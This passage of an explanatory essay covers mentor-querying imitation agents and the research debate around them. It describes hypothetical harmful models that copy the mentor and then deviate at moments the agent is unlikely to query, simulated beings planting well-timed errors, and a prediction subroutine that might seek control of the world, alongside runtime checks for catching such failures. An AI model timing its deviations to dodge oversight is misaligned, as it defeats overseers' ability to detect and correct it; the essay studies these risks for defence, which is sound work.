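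Cohen also expected many harmful models to depart from the truth at the same important moments, so that one query would expose them all. Christiano objected that the agent is most likely to query the mentor at those moments, so a capable model would do better to depart from the truth at a less important one. The objection seems right to the extent that the models are capable.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that harmful models could all copy the mentor until the true model had left the top set, and only then start to differ from the mentor. Cohen answered that the supermartingale argument rules this out if α is low enough. Harmful models can then make the agent query more often, but they can't make it do anything on its own that the mentor would never do.

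This protection is much weaker without realizability, when the agent's class of models doesn't include the true one. A harmful model that captures the mentor's quirks better than any honest model in the class gains weight on average at each query, and may end up as the agent's only model. Christiano suspected that a full answer would have to deal with both harmful models and the absence of the true model together.

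Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a rule that asks less. It assumes two possible answers, a mentor who doesn't choose randomly, a true model with prior weight at least w, and harmful models with a combined prior weight of at most b. The agent adds up the prior weight of the surviving models behind each answer. It gives an answer alone if that answer leads by more than b or has no opposition, and otherwise asks. The number of queries is then roughly

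log(1/b) + b/w

If b is 0.01 and w is one in a million, the agent needs on the order of 10,000 queries instead of a million. Christiano expected a mentor who chooses randomly to require the square of b/w, which would be 100 million queries here.

In the original thousand-model example, an agent following Kosoy's rule never needs to query the mentor. But if the true model is the one that predicts "no" at step 500, the agent wrongly answers "yes" at that step. Kosoy assumes such an error is safe because harmless models outvote the rest, but she acknowledges that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if a harmless model recommended each one.

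Cohen and Hutter reconstruct Christiano's 2016 argument for why a harmful model might have much prior weight, which they call the Cartesian Demon Argument. A predictor that favours short programs will consider a program that simulates a world with intelligent beings. The beings suspect that some predictor is simulating them, so they broadcast data that match an important world they could exploit, and add well-timed mistakes that serve their interests. "Intelligent beings promoting their interests" takes little space to describe, so the program might be short enough to count as plausible.

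Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. A model that draws directly from that distribution explains the same data without the beings, so it should be simpler. This reply holds only if the distribution has a short description that doesn't involve the beings. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers it possible but not likely that his argument is correct for the systems people will build.

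The KL bounds cover only the agent's actions, so Cohen and Hutter also consider harm from the calculation itself. Good prediction may require a subroutine that decides what to think about, and that subroutine might seek control of the world to make its predictions more accurate. They argue that the subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computer before a prediction is finished. The simplest explanation of what those choices do therefore covers only the computation, and gives the subroutine no reason to consider effects outside it. The argument depends on which explanation a learned subroutine would adopt, and they offer no experiment to test this.

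### An ensemble is not a posterior

Builders can't compute an exact posterior over large neural networks. They train a network by gradually adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, which produces one model instead of a weighted list. Hubinger compared this to picking the model with the most weight and thought it would be very difficult to get a set of the highest-weighted models this way. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that there is strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike, and that the differences will probably shrink as networks get larger.

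Suppose each of five networks misjudges 10% of unfamiliar situations. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together in about one in 100,000 such situations. But if a gap in the training data causes nine-tenths of the errors and affects every network in the same way, all five are wrong together in 9% of them, and adding more networks doesn't reduce that rate. In those cases the networks agree on a wrong answer, so θ is close to zero and the agent acts without asking the mentor.

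Even a perfectly random sample from the posterior would cover less than the top set. Suppose a rival model with 1% of the posterior weight assigns zero probability to some action. With α at 0.001, the top set always includes that rival. A random sample of five models would include it only about 5% of the time, and the builder would need to draw 459 models to include it 99% of the time.

A builder could instead search for models that disagree. Kosoy proposed training, for each prediction, a second model that predicts the opposite, and comparing how quickly the two train or how large their parameters become. If the opposite prediction fits the past almost as easily, the agent should ask the mentor. The query rule of Sekhari and colleagues includes a similar search. Among the models that fit the past reasonably well, it looks for the one that differs most from the current prediction. Searching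 this way can find competing models that random restarts would miss, but only if the model class contains them. It also takes extra computation at every step. Christiano raised a similar concern about computation, since he expects efficient learners to run one model most of the time.

Plaut and colleagues avoid the posterior because it is hard to compute in complex environments. Their agent also asks about inputs far from those it has learned from, so a shared error doesn't stop it from asking about unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't need to know how quickly danger rises with distance, but the measure of distance is a weak point. For example, two clients' email addresses can differ by one letter, and an agent that treats them as similar may send one client's details to the other.

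### Practical rules for when to ask

Robotics researchers had already built imitators that ask for help. Cohen and colleagues describe three, each a variation on DAgger:

- SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2017) uses a second predictor to estimate the imitator's error, and asks when the estimate passes a threshold.
- EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues, 2019) asks much more often but doesn't always act on the answer, so that it meets more varied situations. It uses the mentor's action when its own is too far from hers, or when the members of an ensemble disagree enough.
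- LazyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2021) starts asking at SafeDAgger's threshold and continues until the estimated error falls below a lower one. It makes more queries in total, but interrupts the mentor less often.

Cohen and colleagues report that these experiments found limited losses with few labels. All the experiments used environments that restart, so they provide little evidence about an agent whose first serious mistake is permanent.

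A threshold also works differently from θ. If an agent asks only when disagreement exceeds 0.1, models that differ by 0.09 never prompt a query, so the agent never gets the answers that would show which one is right. Under the θ rule, it would ask on 9% of those steps. The one-step bound doesn't apply if the agent acts on a single network's prediction or an ensemble's average instead of the minimum.

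LazyDAgger's longer handovers fit the proofs, because the agent may always give the mentor extra steps as long as that decision doesn't depend on what she is about to do. Suppose θ stays at 0.05 for 200 steps. The agent would interrupt her about ten times, for one step each. If it kept her for ten steps each time, it would interrupt her only about seven times, but she would make about 70 of the decisions. In practice she would probably make fewer, since her extra answers should bring θ down sooner.

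### What people do when the agent calls them in

The proofs treat the mentor as a source of random answers that is always available and never changes. Human mentors differ from this in several ways, which affect different parts of the argument.

| What the mentor does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Acts differently when she takes over mid-task | The comparison of whole histories |
| Answers late | The one-step bound |
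| Gets tired as queries mount up | The comparison of whole histories, and the top-set proof if the models ignore tiredness |
| Has moods that the history doesn't record | The top-set proof, if the models ignore who acted |
| Makes random slips | Nothing, but the guarantee includes the slips |

A driver who takes the wheel at speed may need a few seconds to notice a cyclist. Her policy then depends on who was driving before, which violates fairness. If the models account for who was driving, the agent can still learn how she behaves after a handover, and the one-step bound still holds. But the whole-history proof no longer applies, because it assumes she chooses the same way in both runs. Earlier warnings and longer handovers should reduce the difference in her behavior.

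The environment can be unfair too. Kosoy pointed out that a user taking an action is a physically different event from an AI taking the same action, and that something might exploit the difference. For instance, a message the agent sends may carry a different timestamp from one the mentor types, and a client's software might react to the timestamp.

The second line of the one-step derivation fails when the mentor answers late, because it requires a query to produce an action from her own distribution. Suppose θ is 0.05 and she misses the deadline one time in five. Then on 1% of steps the agent takes some default action, such as doing nothing. If she would never have chosen that default in that situation, the divergence is infinite. A builder can choose a default that she might plausibly have chosen, or have the agent call her before it reaches a doubtful situation. Calling early requires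 predicting what comes next, which a pure imitator doesn't learn to do.

Delays get worse when many agents share a mentor. If a hundred agents each ask on 0.5% of steps, the mentor gets one call every two steps on average. But if something new happens to all of them at once, she may get a hundred calls together. Christiano raised the possibility of many systems stopping to wait at the same time. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, and she said people should question that assumption.

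The mentor's moods cause a subtler problem. Suppose she wakes up each day inclined to choose vegetarian restaurants for everyone or for no one, with equal probability. When she makes all the choices, her second answer of the day always matches her first. If the agent makes the first choice, her answer matches it only half the time. Whether they match depends on who chose first, even though she ignores this, because her own first choice reflects her mood and the agent's doesn't. A model that correctly describes how she acts alone gives a mismatch zero probability, so the first mismatch rules it out. To address this, the builder can record clues to her state, such as hours on shift, or have her make all of a day's choices instead of single ones.

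The mentor's random mistakes are part of her policy, so every bound still holds, but the agent may reproduce them. Sekhari and colleagues' learner aims for the expert's most likely action, which filters out occasional mistakes but also deliberate choices that the expert rarely makes. They also extend their method to several experts with different strengths, none of whom has to be good everywhere. That could suit a task for which no single person would be a safe mentor.

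### Checking an agent while it runs

A builder can't confirm most of these assumptions in advance, but can look for signs of failure once the agent is working:

1. Before each step, record θ and the predictions of the models in the top set. The running total of θ estimates the limit on whole-history divergence, provided the top set contains the true policy.
2. After each query, compare the mentor's choice with those predictions.
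3. On a small random share of the remaining steps, have the mentor act anyway. Decide this after computing the predictions, and don't tell her which calls are checks.
4. Group the comparisons by type of situation before looking at them.

The second step would expose the agent that settled on a probability of 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. After 6,400 queries, the mentor has said yes about 3,240 times, but the model predicts 3,840, a difference of about 15 standard deviations. A builder can also compare the model with a rival model chosen in advance. By Ville's inequality, if the original model is right, there is at most a 1% chance that the rival ever assigns the mentor's answers 100 times the probability that the original does.

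The random checks are necessary because the agent asks with probability θ, so it almost never tests situations in which its models agree. The checks don't weaken the proofs, since they only let the mentor take more of the actions.

In a made-up month, a learning agent at a travel agency recommends 10,000 restaurants, a tenth of them for families with children. None of its models accounts for children. θ is 0.002 throughout, and the mentor also acts on a random 2% of the other steps.

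| | Without children | With children |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of a star, according to the models | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a star, according to the mentor | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected queries | 18 | 2 |
| Expected random checks | 180 | 20 |
| Choices without a star in the checks, predicted | 18 | 2 |
| Choices without a star in the checks, actual average | 18 | 14 |

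θ adds up to 20, which suggests a divergence of at most 20 nats. The true figure is about 790 nats, nearly all from the families. Two queries about families are too few to reveal the problem, but 14 choices without a star in 20 checks would be very surprising if the models were right, with a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Without the grouping, the builder would see 32 such choices where the models predict 20. That is 2.8 standard deviations, which is easier to dismiss as bad luck.

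The checks take ten times as much of the mentor's time as the queries. The builder could check less often as results accumulate, and concentrate the checks on types of situation that have had few so far.

The agent can't correct this error by itself, because no model in its class distinguishes families from other clients. The builder has to add models that do. A prior weight chosen to fit answers already in the log isn't a real prior, so the new guarantee should count only answers that come in afterwards.

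Random checks are much worse at finding rare errors. If 200 checks find no choice that the models rule out, the builder can be 95% confident only that such choices make up less than about 1.5% of the total. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million checks.

The checks also show what the mentor does, but the most dangerous error is an action the agent takes that she never would. At each check, the agent could sample its own action without carrying it out, and the builder could show it to her afterwards. She might still miss the danger in an unfamiliar action, as she might when vetoing proposals, and the agent may never sample the worst actions during a check.
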